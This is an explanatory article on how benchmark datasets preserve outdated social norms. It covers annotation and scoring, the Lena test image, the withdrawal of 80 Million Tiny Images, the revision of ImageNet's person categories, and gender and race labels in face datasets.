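# Outdated social norms in benchmark datasets and their effect on current AI systems

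## What benchmark datasets are and how a social norm in one becomes outdated

A benchmark dataset is a shared collection of examples that many research groups use to train or score their AI systems, so that they can compare results. Some of the datasets in use today are decades old, and a few of those took their categories or records from even older sources. The makers of these datasets had to decide which words to use for people, which traits to record and what behaviour to count as acceptable, and they mostly followed the norms of the people around them. Those norms change, but the dataset usually stays the same, and developers may keep using it for new systems long after people have abandoned the norms it reflects.

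### Datasets, labels and benchmarks

Most machine learning datasets resemble a table in which each row holds one example, such as a photograph, a website comment or a person's loan application. Often the row also holds a label, the answer a system should give for that example, such as "dog" for a photograph or "offensive" for a comment. The people who assign or check labels are called annotators. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) stresses that people have to make data and that how they make it limits what it can contain. For example, an infrared camera records the heat of a face but not the colour of the eyes.

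Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four components: a learning problem that fixes what a system must predict, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the results. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Current methods read about 99.87 percent of the digits correctly, so researchers now regard MNIST as solved. Benchmarking is older than MNIST. Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on character recognition and sent his data to other researchers by post. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made benchmarking the norm in the late 1980s, after years of paying for AI projects whose progress it could not judge.

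According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, developers may do what they like with the training set but must then rank their models on the test set. Ciston compares training data to a student's study guide and test data to the final exam. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. During scoring, the model stays fixed, and a program compares its answers with labels that were not used in training. An old convention in the training data therefore affects a model's output, while the same convention in the test data affects which model scores highest, and so which one people publish, copy or sell.

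Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of mostly unlabelled text, much of it from the internet. The text can include old books and newspapers. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. According to Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) in *The Gold in Bias*, developers usually train the model further on small sets of examples for a task, or they collect human judgements of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predictions to steer the first. Pretraining text has no column of labels, so any convention it contains is in the sentences themselves.

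### How a convention enters a dataset

Suppose a team in 2012 is building a dataset of website comments, each labeled "offensive" or "acceptable". The team must first decide what the dataset is for. Labeling the comments a moderator would delete would produce a different dataset from labeling those that would hurt the person they are about. No established theory settles this choice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) observe in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that dataset creation in machine learning follows no clear theoretical framework.

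If the team also wants to record which group a comment insults, it next needs a list of groups, and a group missing from the list can never appear as a target. Makers often borrow such lists. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) point out in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, relies on word hierarchies from the 1980s. Government records also depend on the categories their makers choose. Ciston cites research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza on the data that European states keep about migrants. They found that the states recorded marital status and education at different levels of detail, and traced those differences to how each state perceived the people it was cataloguing.

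A dataset's source material reflects the social norms of where and when it was written. Comments from one website in one year depend on who wrote there, what they found funny and what moderators had already removed.

Then the team hires annotators, who bring the views of their own place and time, and writes instructions for them. Asking annotators to mark whatever "a reasonable adult" would object to leaves them to judge what is objectionable, whereas telling them to ignore mild jokes about women drivers would make the social norm part of the instructions. Later users need to know which happened, but often can't find out. Ciston advises them to look for the original instructions and warns that many datasets have incomplete documentation or none.

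Annotators disagree, so the team has to merge their votes. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would call a certain joke acceptable and 40 percent would call it offensive, a random panel of five has a majority for "acceptable" about 68 percent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 percent of the time. Majority voting thus turns divided public opinion into a nearly unanimous answer key, and larger panels remove more of the minority view, which may be the majority view a decade later. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, one noisy label per example is optimal for benchmarking. That finding is about ranking models, not social change, but single labels would also keep the 40 percent visible across the dataset as a whole.

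Last, the team picks a scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the standard one as an average of penalties:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one of n test examples, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty when the model's answer and the label differ. The formula treats the label as correct, regardless of when it was assigned. If 40 of 1,000 test comments have labels that depend on a convention people have since dropped, a system that follows the present convention and makes no other mistakes scores 96 percent, while one that follows the old convention scores 100 percent. Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe when such a score fairly estimates performance on new cases. One of their standard conditions is that the test examples come from the same distribution as the new cases. Once people would label the same comment differently, that condition no longer holds, and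 the score estimates how well the system would have done in 2012.

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue that countless subjective decisions go into a dataset. Once the dataset is established and working smoothly, they argue, researchers lose sight of those decisions and tend to treat it as a neutral scientific object.

### Definition of an outdated norm

"Outdated" needs a stricter meaning than "old and embarrassing". A dataset contains an outdated norm when three conditions hold:

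- A social convention C shaped part of its content. Under a different convention, the dataset would have a different category, record, passage or correct answer at that point.
- C became fixed in the dataset at a time t, when its makers, or the people whose records and texts they used, accepted C.
- A named group or institution G, existing today, rejects C.

The third condition matters most because, without it, a critic can appeal to what "we" now think without saying who "we" are. Maghool and Ceravolo similarly treat bias as deviation from a chosen reference standard rather than from an objective truth, so the same output can be biased in one setting and intended in another. LaCroix and Luccioni reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. They recommend that AI researchers talk about "values" rather than "ethics" because values belong to somebody, and a researcher who uses the word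 has to say whose values they are.

The definition describes a relation between a dataset and a present-day body. It leaves open whether that body is right, and which body to choose is a separate dispute. The definition is therefore compatible with moral realism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. A moral realist may still reasonably find it weak, because on that view an old label endorsing cruelty was already wrong when an annotator wrote it, whether or not opinion has changed since.

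Several other faults look like outdated norms but need different remedies. A label error is a label that was wrong under the dataset's own rules when it was assigned, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an average error rate of 3.3 percent in some of the most commonly used datasets, with rates up to 10 percent in a few. Those figures do not measure outdated norms, because annotators who carefully followed the original instructions would correct the label errors but still reproduce the norms.

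Unrepresentative sampling means that some groups of people are missing or underrepresented in a dataset. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) cites audits that found established benchmarks mostly covered white, male and Western slices of the world. Adding photographs of other people would fix the sample but not a bad list of categories.

An outdated fact is simpler than an outdated norm. If a dataset names a former president as the current one, its answer was once correct and became wrong when someone else took office, without any change in what people consider acceptable. Adding a date to the answer is enough to fix it.

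An accurate record of an unequal past is the hardest thing to distinguish from an outdated norm. In a popular exercise, students predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. LaCroix and Luccioni note that sex and ticket price account for most of the predictive power, because women and richer passengers survived more often. They call the task "perhaps morally dubious", especially when people teach it without mentioning the inequality. That is a reasonable criticism of the exercise, but the passenger records are correct, and changing them to suit present values would make them false. Using the pattern as a rule for whom to rescue would introduce an outdated norm.

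### Four forms

Outdated norms take four forms, which differ in where an auditor has to look.

A category is a name or group that annotators use to sort people. The problem can be the name itself or the idea that anyone should be sorted that way.

A recorded decision is one that an official, a lender or an employer once made about a person, such as a refusal of credit, an arrest or an entry on a form, and that the dataset stores as fact. Ciston gives the example of software for predicting "future criminals" from historical crime records. ProPublica journalists found that its predictions were grossly inaccurate and targeted Black people. The arrest records may accurately show what the police did, but they become a problem when a developer reads them as a record of who deserved arrest.

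When a text expresses an attitude, no label or data column records it. A 1910 newspaper article on the proper place of wives is an ordinary item in a pretraining collection, one document among millions.

A judgement used as the correct answer has far more influence than an attitude expressed in the text. When annotators mark a joke as acceptable and a benchmark's scoring program checks new systems against that label, the annotators' opinion determines which answers count as correct. The same sentence can involve both an attitude and a judgement. For example, a sneer in an old newspaper expresses an attitude, and an annotator who labels it harmless adds a judgement.

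### Hard cases

LaCroix and Luccioni mention "chimneysweep" and "harlot" as examples of outdated terms in ImageNet's hierarchy. "Chimneysweep" is a dated word that someone making an image dataset today would hardly think of. It doesn't meet the definition of an outdated norm, though, because it names a job without insulting those who do it, and no group is known for rejecting it. "Harlot" includes a moral judgment of women, so finding a present-day body that rejects it should be easy, but a critic still has to name one to meet the definition.

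The definition has to be applied to a dataset in a given use, because the same text can serve different purposes. Archivists who keep a collection of old texts for historians may preserve a slur as evidence that people once found the word acceptable, without adopting that convention themselves. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) makes a similar distinction in its inclusive language guidance, which tells authors to avoid the noun "invalid" for a disabled person in all instances, "except when used in a direct quote" (IEEE, 2024). If a developer then adds the archived texts to the training data of a general chatbot, nothing marks the slur as a quotation, and the model learns it as a normal way to continue a sentence. Curators have also begun to distinguish between uses. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), the Boston house prices dataset of 1978 stays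 public so that researchers can reproduce old results and study social bias, but other uses are discouraged.

A field for sex with two permitted values shows why G must be named. IEEE's guide defines gender identity as a person's internal sense of gender and lists "they/them" among the pronouns that express it. A column labelled as gender identity that allows only two values conflicts with that guidance. LaCroix and Luccioni also cite a survey by Stańczak and Augenstein that criticises language processing research for treating gender as binary and so erasing some people. Yet many institutions still record two values, and a column copied from birth certificates may match them exactly. The field is therefore outdated relative to some bodies and current relative to others, so inspecting the column can't settle whether it is outdated.

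The best-documented case is the test image known as "Lena". In 1973 Alexander Sawchuk and colleagues at the University of Southern California wanted a new image for testing their processing methods. They scanned the top of the centrefold from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, which showed the face and bare shoulder of the Swedish model Lena Forsén. AOL's *Trade body urges removal of Playboy centrefold test image from members' journals* reports that the engineers defended the choice by pointing to the face and the mixture of light and dark. Researchers used the image for fifty years to demonstrate compression and editing techniques. In 1996 the outgoing editor of an IEEE journal, explaining why he had not acted against it, wrote that it was no surprise that a mostly male field had been drawn to a picture of an attractive woman.

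IEEE has since changed its position. *New Guidelines for Using the “Lena Image”* (2024), a notice on IEEE's portal for editors, is dated 1 February 2024. AOL quotes a later message from Terry Benzel, a vice-president of the IEEE Computer Society, announcing that from 1 April new manuscripts could not include the image. The decision came from IEEE, not the Computer Society. Benzel cited a motion of IEEE's publishing board, and *Create Graphics for Your Article*, IEEE's advice to journal authors, states the rule for IEEE as a whole.

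The picture meets all three conditions. The convention was that a cropped pin-up is ordinary material for an engineering paper, the time t is 1973, and the group G is IEEE. The case is unusually clear because IEEE printed the picture for decades and now rejects it. The photograph has no label or text, so it fits the four forms awkwardly, but it is nearest to an expressed attitude. IEEE's reasons are also mixed. Its policy summary refers to material that people can perceive as degrading to women, which reflects a change in convention. But IEEE also cites the wishes of Forsén, the woman pictured, who asked the field in 2019 to retire the picture. Her request would have force even if nobody's view of pin-ups had changed. Some engineers add an objection unrelated to norms, that a 512 by 512 pixel scan from a 1970s machine is a poor test of modern equipment.

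### Why old datasets stay in use

Researchers kept using the Lena image for half a century partly because everyone else was using it. They can show that a new method beats the previous one only if both were tested on the same material, so benchmark organisers freeze their data. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) describes a dataset that nobody may add to or later curate unless the benchmark's rules provide for it, so that the target of comparison stays stable. Freezing the data also keeps the convention in place. Some organisers do allow changes. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes "living" datasets that grow or become more accurate over time, and gives earth science and health care as fields that need live data. But correcting most of the older social datasets means releasing a new version, whose scores cannot be compared with the published ones.

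Researchers also reuse datasets because, as Koch and colleagues point out, building a large one takes money and labour, and sometimes access to material such as medical records that only a few institutions hold. A small laboratory will usually download an existing dataset instead.

Outdated datasets also stay in use out of habit. Ciston suggests that people keep using datasets they know to be harmful because these seem efficient, because colleagues use them, or because they are the easiest to get. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which researchers have used thousands of times as a "toy" exercise, far from the community whose illness it records. Denton and colleagues explain this more generally by describing benchmark datasets as infrastructure in four senses. Datasets determine what a model learns. They set the standard by which a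 field measures progress. They serve as a "model organism", like the fruit fly in biology, a cheap and convenient substitute for something more complicated. And they underlie commercial products, since researchers move between universities and companies and take their methods with them. People rarely notice infrastructure that works for them, but it can be jarring to those it was not built for. The paper proposes a programme of historical research and reports no measurements, so its claims about habit are plausible but unproven.

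Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was in machine learning research from 2015 to 2020. They took papers from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers and their datasets, and grouped them by task, such as face recognition or translation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when the papers use all the task's datasets equally and 1 when they all use a single one. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, they found that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 over the period, though the rise was weaker in language research. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. In more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8 percent of dataset use involved data made for another task. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The conventions of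 a few groups of dataset makers could therefore spread widely, although Koch and colleagues did not examine what those conventions were.

Newer figures are limited. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on data about students, found 172 open datasets in 204 papers, and 116 of the datasets (67.4 percent) came from earlier publications. Reuse is therefore still common in that field. But the survey covers one small field and measures the share of datasets that are reused, rather than the concentration that Koch and colleagues measured, so it doesn't show whether the wider trend has continued since 2020.

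## Categories for people in image datasets

Many image datasets took their categories for people from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. Two very large collections of the late 2000s, 80 Million Tiny Images and ImageNet, used WordNet's nouns to label photographs. Those nouns included slurs, insults and terms from some old ways of classifying people, and few researchers publicly discussed them before 2019.

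### WordNet's nouns as image labels

WordNet's editors grouped words that share a meaning, such as "car" and "auto", into entries called synsets and gave each synset a short definition. They arranged the synsets in a hierarchy, in which a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. According to ImageNet's website, WordNet has more than 100,000 synsets, over 80,000 of them nouns.

A dictionary has good reason to include insults, since people use them and readers may need to look them up. WordNet defines "snob" without claiming that any particular person is one. ImageNet used the word to label photographs of real people, which implied that each of them was a snob and that a computer could learn to see this in a photograph.

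Some of the judgements come from a category's place in the hierarchy rather than its name. *Excavating AI* (2019), by the technology scholar Crawford and the artist Paglen, describes where ImageNet, following WordNet, placed different kinds of body. The category "adult body" had two subclasses, male and female. An old term for intersex people was in a different branch, under "person", then "sensualist", then "bisexual". Crawford and Paglen compare this with the Library of Congress, which used to file books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". A task force of the American Library Association persuaded the library to change that heading in 1972, thirteen years before work on WordNet began.

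### 80 Million Tiny Images

In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman wanted to know how many pictures a computer would need to recognise things by simple comparison. Their program classified a new photograph using the labels of the most similar images in a huge collection. The method needed pictures of almost everything, so they extracted all 75,846 non-abstract nouns from WordNet and searched for each one on seven image search engines. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. Removing duplicates and blank pictures left 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that the collection would fit on one hard disk.

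Each picture's label was the word used to search for it. Only non-abstract nouns were included, but that rule did not exclude insults for people. Torralba and colleagues checked a hand-labelled sample of 3,526 images and found that the share matching their search word fell over the first hundred or so results for a word, then levelled off at about 44 percent. They knew of methods for cleaning up such data but judged them impractical for a dataset this large.

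The experiments could tolerate many wrong labels because they used WordNet's hierarchy to classify images at a broader level. If one similar picture is labelled "nurse" and another "grandfather", both are evidence that a new photograph shows a person. A picture labelled with an insult would be equally good evidence, so the experiments gave little reason to read the list of words.

Twelve years later, Prabhu and Birhane did read it. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, published a chart of how many images the dataset held under a selection of slurs and other offensive nouns. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that nearly 2,000 pictures carried one racist slur for Black people, and that other labels accused the people shown of sexual crimes. Prabhu and Birhane call the underlying problem the "WordNet effect", because any dataset that borrows WordNet's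 nouns can acquire the same faults. They found it again in Tencent ML-Images, a Chinese collection of about 18 million pictures. It still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's own curators had by then marked as unsafe. (Prabhu and Birhane describe these at one point as categories that are hard to picture, but the curators had marked them as offensive or sensitive.)

The slurs themselves may not count as an outdated norm. Most were as unacceptable among computer scientists in 2008 as they are now, and ImageNet's makers tried to filter them out only a year later. The change is in the research practice of turning a borrowed word list into labels without anyone reading it first. The 2008 dataset's own makers are among those who now reject it. "It is clear that we should have manually screened them," Torralba told the technology site The Register, in a remark that Futurism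 reprinted.

Torralba first said that the team had taken the dataset offline to remove the offending images and categories. The three makers then decided to withdraw it permanently. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they blamed the automated collection procedure and its use of WordNet nouns. They explained that people could not find every offensive picture by eye because the dataset had 80 million images, each only 32 by 32 pixels. They asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. By then, according to VentureBeat, other publications had cited it more than 1,700 times.

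The explanation is convincing for the pictures but less so for the words. Someone reading one noun every two seconds would finish all 75,062 in about 42 hours, and Prabhu and Birhane had recommended that the curators delete the offensive nouns and keep the rest. But deleting nouns would not have removed offensive pictures filed under harmless words, and there were probably many of those because so many labels were wrong. One person checking a picture every second without a break would need two and a half years to get through them all.

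The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images did not extend to CIFAR-10, a derivative dataset, meaning one built by selecting and relabelling examples from another. Researchers in Toronto had taken 60,000 of the tiny images, 6,000 for each of ten classes, and relabelled them because the original search words were so unreliable. The ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so CIFAR-10 inherited none of WordNet's words for people, and it stayed in circulation as a standard test. Its larger companion, CIFAR-100, includes baby, boy, girl, man and woman as classes. The relabelling therefore removed the slurs but kept a division of people into two sexes. It also left in use pictures that had been gathered without asking the people in them.

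### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's creators took more care over both the words and the pictures. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes the procedure. It was written by Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Jia Deng and Li Fei-Fei, who had helped create ImageNet. In 2009 the original team removed every synset whose WordNet definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This filter missed the many offensive synsets whose definitions had no such warning.

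The team then searched for pictures of each remaining noun on several search engines, using translations and related terms for variety. Image search was only about 10 percent accurate at the time, so people had to check the results. Yang and colleagues wrote in a 2019 post on the project's website that this work involved more than 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate images. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw one category with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that showed the category. The team kept a picture once enough workers had chosen it, and required more agreement for categories that were hard to recognise.

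A worker who got the category "snob" could pick the pictures that looked most like snobs, or pick none. Workers were not asked whether anyone can recognise a snob by sight, or whether "snob" should be a category. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer yes when asked whether something is in a picture. Search engines made this worse by returning the most distinctive pictures for a word. For "Bahamian" they returned mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers who approved those pictures followed their instructions correctly, so the resulting stereotype was not a label error.

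The full dataset, released in 2011, had about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Of these, 2,832 were categories of people, containing roughly 8 percent of the pictures. Most researchers worked with a smaller set of 1,000 categories from an annual competition, and only three of those were people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. This may explain why the other person categories attracted so little attention for ten years.

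Crawford and Paglen examined each of ImageNet's 2,833 categories for people (the curators count 2,832). The category with the most pictures was "gal", followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Others sorted people by race, nationality, job, wealth, behaviour and moral character, and many were slurs or sexual insults aimed at women. A photograph of a child in sunglasses was filed under "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane under "snob", and a young man with a beer under "alcoholic". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although the two ranks can't be told apart by appearance.

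These examples raise two objections. Many people no longer accept some of the words for anybody, and a curator could fix that by deleting them. "Debtor" is still an ordinary word, but using it as a label assumes that a photograph can show whether someone owes money. Crawford and Paglen connect that assumption with physiognomy, the discredited nineteenth-century belief that a person's character is visible in the face. If they are right, the outdated convention is reading character from appearance, and a dataset could follow it while using only polite words.

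Crawford and Paglen demonstrated the problem with ImageNet Roulette, a website that ran a model they had trained on the person categories alone. The site looked for a face in an uploaded photograph and returned the label the model scored highest. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reported that some users got "woman" or "person", one label was "microeconomist", and many people got racist results. The site was a good way to show the public what the categories contained, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary products would behave the same way, because the model could choose only from person categories and Crawford and Paglen published no count of its answers.

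### The ImageNet team's revision

Yang and colleagues posted a summary of their repair on 17 September 2019, two days before the date on *Excavating AI*. The team had started work in September 2018 and had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, so the repair did not begin as a response to the essay. The two groups were at least in contact, since Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the team, in their acknowledgements.

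The team had several reasons for changing the data instead of leaving the problem to model builders. A model trained to be right about most examples tends to simplify, and can exaggerate a bias already in the data. Methods for correcting this during training often reduce accuracy, and most of them need labels for race or sex. The team also thought the timing was right because models had become nearly perfect on the 1,000 competition categories, so researchers were likely to turn to the rest of ImageNet, including its categories for people.

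The team first had twelve graduate students from its own department, who came from four countries, mark each of the 2,832 category names as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. "Sensitive" covered words that can hurt when applied wrongly, and the instructions gave as examples classification by race, nationality, religion, politics, sex or sexual orientation, along with unflattering words such as "underling". The students could assume that every label was recognisable in a picture, since the team left that question for later. To keep doubtful words off the safe list, the team told them not to mark a category safe if they could think of any reason against it.

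The students marked 1,593 categories as either offensive or sensitive, and the team called all of these "unsafe". The unsafe list includes "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "Anglo-Saxon", so it is much broader than a list of offensive labels, although people often quote the number that way. The paper gives only the combined total, but the earlier post mentions 2,394 categories marked safe or sensitive, which would leave 438 marked offensive. If the post and the paper use the same round of marking, about 1,155 of the 1,593 were words that the students considered acceptable in themselves but risky to put on a stranger's picture. The 438 do not all reflect outdated norms, since the team also counted harsh but current words, such as "racist", as offensive.

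The remaining 1,239 categories went to workers on Mechanical Turk, who rated their "imageability". Psychologists use this term for how easily a word brings a picture to mind. The workers rated each category from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless raters, the team mixed in words with obvious answers, such as "skier", which should get a 5, and calculated each worker's error on them:

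Error = √( (1/|Q|) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Here Q is the set of test words the worker rated, x̂ᵢ is the worker's rating of word i, and xᵢ is the correct rating, always 1 or 5. The team excluded every worker with an error of 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would have an error of exactly 2 and be excluded. For each category, the team collected ratings until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones, which took 8.8 ratings on average.

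The median category scored 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 4, which 158 categories reached, including "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20). The other 1,081, such as "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20), fell below it. They say that the threshold is a judgement and that other researchers may change it.

Their numbers agree with the official releases. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, give the totals for the 2011 version and for the revised one of 2021:

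| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Marked unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |
| Whole of ImageNet, 2011 | 21,841 | 14,197,087 |
| Whole of ImageNet, 2021 | 19,167 | 13,153,500 |

The release removed 2,674 categories from the dataset, 1,593 of them unsafe and 1,081 hard to picture, along with all 1,043,587 of their images. (Luccioni and Crawford write at one point that 2,674 person categories became 158, but 2,674 is the number removed.) This went further than the paper, in which the team planned to delete only the unsafe categories and advised people not to train models on the ones that were hard to picture.

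A third part of the repair dealt with who appears in the pictures. Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 images from 139 of the remaining categories. Women were underrepresented overall, and on average only 6.2 percent of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin. These imbalances are a problem with the sampling of images rather than the category names. The team decided not to publish the individual records, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person in the photograph. It proposed a web tool that would remove pictures of overrepresented groups on request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without the records, other researchers cannot measure whether a model makes more mistakes on one group than on another.

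### What remained after the revision

Luccioni and Crawford examined the 2021 version and still found many problems, some of them simply poor organization. The person categories included both "professor" and "assistant professor", and two separate versions of "captain". Animals appeared under "zookeeper". "President" and "ex-president" were different categories, although every president shown had since left office, so the "president" label was factually out of date rather than a sign of an outdated norm.

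They also found that deleting a category did not always delete its pictures. Many images had belonged to more than one category, so 25,593 images from the 2011 person categories were still in the dataset under another label. Some changes were harmless, as when a "songstress" became a "singer", but other pictures lost a label for a person and kept one for underwear or a body part. Pictures from "cover girl" now counted as examples of "G-string", and pictures from "lover" as examples of "bosom".

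Stereotypes also remained. Luccioni and Crawford report that the "rapper" category contained only Black men and "legal representative" only men in business suits. Yang and colleagues had earlier recorded dark skin in 66.4 percent of the "rapper" pictures they sampled. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns race and the other skin tone, and a Black man can have a medium skin tone on the scale Yang's team used.

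Luccioni and Crawford's more serious argument is that the two criteria behind the revision, safety and imageability, could not have worked. On safety, they point to pictures under "sleeper" of people photographed without their knowledge on trains and in bed, and to graphic images of childbirth under "birth". They object that the team never defined safety or said who the pictures were supposed to be safe for.

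The students judged whether words were offensive, not whether images were, as Luccioni and Crawford describe, so part of this criticism is mistaken. Yang and colleagues state that "safe" means only that the label itself is not offensive, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible, useless or unethical. The photographs of sleeping people therefore show how much the repair left undone, not that the criterion was misapplied. Prabhu and Birhane had found comparable pictures, some taken up women's skirts, in the 1,000-category set, which the revision of the person categories did not change.

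It is harder to say for whom the labels are safe. Twelve graduate students from one American university department judged them, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the students represented the people the labels describe. The team acknowledges that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report further categories. The students seem to have applied their instructions unevenly. The instructions gave "woman" as an example of a sensitive label because it classifies people by sex, yet "daughter", "sister" and "mother" all passed.

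The two sides agree about imageability more than the tone of the criticism suggests. "Daughter" scored the maximum of 5 for imageability, probably because raters thought of a daughter they knew. Yang and colleagues cite this case themselves, and concede that a word can be easy to picture but impossible to recognise in a photograph. They also trained a model on 143 of the safe categories, and it did only a little better on the imageable ones, with 63.8 percent correct against 53.0 percent. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy. "Ancient", meaning a person of ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability, yet the model got it right 89 percent of the time, largely because the pictures were of ancient objects.

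The main disagreement is whether a better list of categories could solve the problem. Luccioni and Crawford think it could not, because they see the underlying mistake as "automated essentialism", the belief that a person has a fixed identity which a machine can read from a picture. A woman holding a child may be the child's aunt or nurse. "Stranger" and "friend" describe how two people are related, which a photograph of one of them cannot show. On this view, the norm to abandon is strangers labelling people without their consent, and revising the vocabulary does not change that practice. Crawford and Paglen made much the same argument in 2019. The Art Newspaper (2019) quotes them applauding the team for "taking the first step" while doubting that technical changes to the data would resolve the deeper issues.

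Yang and colleagues would decide case by case which labels to keep. They give the example of a system that identifies swimmers to keep them safe, and suggest that "basketball player" might be better treated as an action, a person interacting with a basketball. They also ask whether "bridegroom" carries too many cultural assumptions to keep. Their position seems stronger for labels that describe what someone is visibly doing, because a photograph can show that a person is swimming. Luccioni and Crawford are more convincing on labels such as "daughter" and "stranger", and keeping only labels for visible activities would remove many of the 158 categories. The revision had even less effect in practice, since Luccioni and Crawford found that few developers had adopted the new version.

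### Gender, race and attractiveness in face datasets

Face datasets rely less on WordNet and usually have far fewer categories, but each picture may have several labels. UTKFace, from the University of Tennessee, contains more than 20,000 faces. According to Crawford and Paglen, each is labelled with an estimated age, a gender (0 for male, 1 for female) and a race (0 to 4 for White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others"). They compare the race list with the four groups into which apartheid South Africa sorted its population. Officials there often classified people by appearance and sometimes reclassified the same person several times. The comparison concerns the method of sorting and is not evidence that the makers of UTKFace copied the South African scheme or shared its aims.

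In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) studied the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in research papers on facial analysis. The databases repeatedly used the same two gender categories, male and female, but had no consistent scheme for race. The great majority cited no source for their definitions of race or gender and did not explain how annotators had assigned the labels. Later users therefore often can't tell whether a label came from the person in the picture or from someone else's guess.

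In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested how consistently different datasets categorize people by race. A model trained on one dataset's race labels learns how those labels were applied, so they compared how models trained on different datasets classified faces. They found evidence that the categories encode stereotypes and tend to exclude ethnic groups whose members don't fit the stereotype. The label "Asian" may refer to different people in different datasets, even though each dataset allows only a fixed list of race labels.

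Official records differ on whether gender has only two values. Scheuerman and colleagues noted in 2020 that some American states allowed non-binary genders on birth certificates and driving licences, while in others people could not change their recorded gender. Face datasets have another problem, because their labels usually record how someone looks to an annotator, and users can easily mistake this for the person's actual gender. Adding a third option would not fix that. When Yang and colleagues labelled ImageNet's pictures, they offered "Male", "Female" and "Unsure", and used "Unsure" both for people with diverse gender expression and for unclear pictures. More than half of the images in the category "birth" were labelled "Unsure" because they showed newborn babies.

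CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2015, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each picture, including "male" and "attractive". The first label records a woman as "not male". The second depends on the annotators' taste, whereas annotators can mostly agree on whether a face has glasses. A model trained on the "attractive" label learns that taste as though it were a feature of the face. Yang and colleagues list quantifying beauty among ethically questionable annotations. Their objection is to scoring people's looks and does not show that taste has changed since 2015, so "attractive" is better described as a contested norm than an outdated one.

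Attempts to make face datasets fairer have often kept the old categories and added to them. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset, with almost a million photographs, after critics showed that its software often failed on darker faces. According to Crawford and Paglen, the dataset still allowed only "male" and "female", and IBM based its gender and age labels partly on the guesses of three online workers per picture. IBM also added measurements of the skull and face, because the dataset's makers considered skin colour too weak a description of human variety. IBM wanted its software to work for more people, but Crawford and Paglen point out that nineteenth-century scientists used skull measurements to rank races.

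Researchers still create labels of this kind. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, observes that earlier work had studied gender only as a binary variable and often treated race as a set of discrete categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) adds new labels for perceived gender, again male or female, and for race or ethnicity to the people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The paper explains that visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising a non-binary person, says that future work is intended to go beyond two genders, and warns that racial classification can erase people who do not fit its categories.

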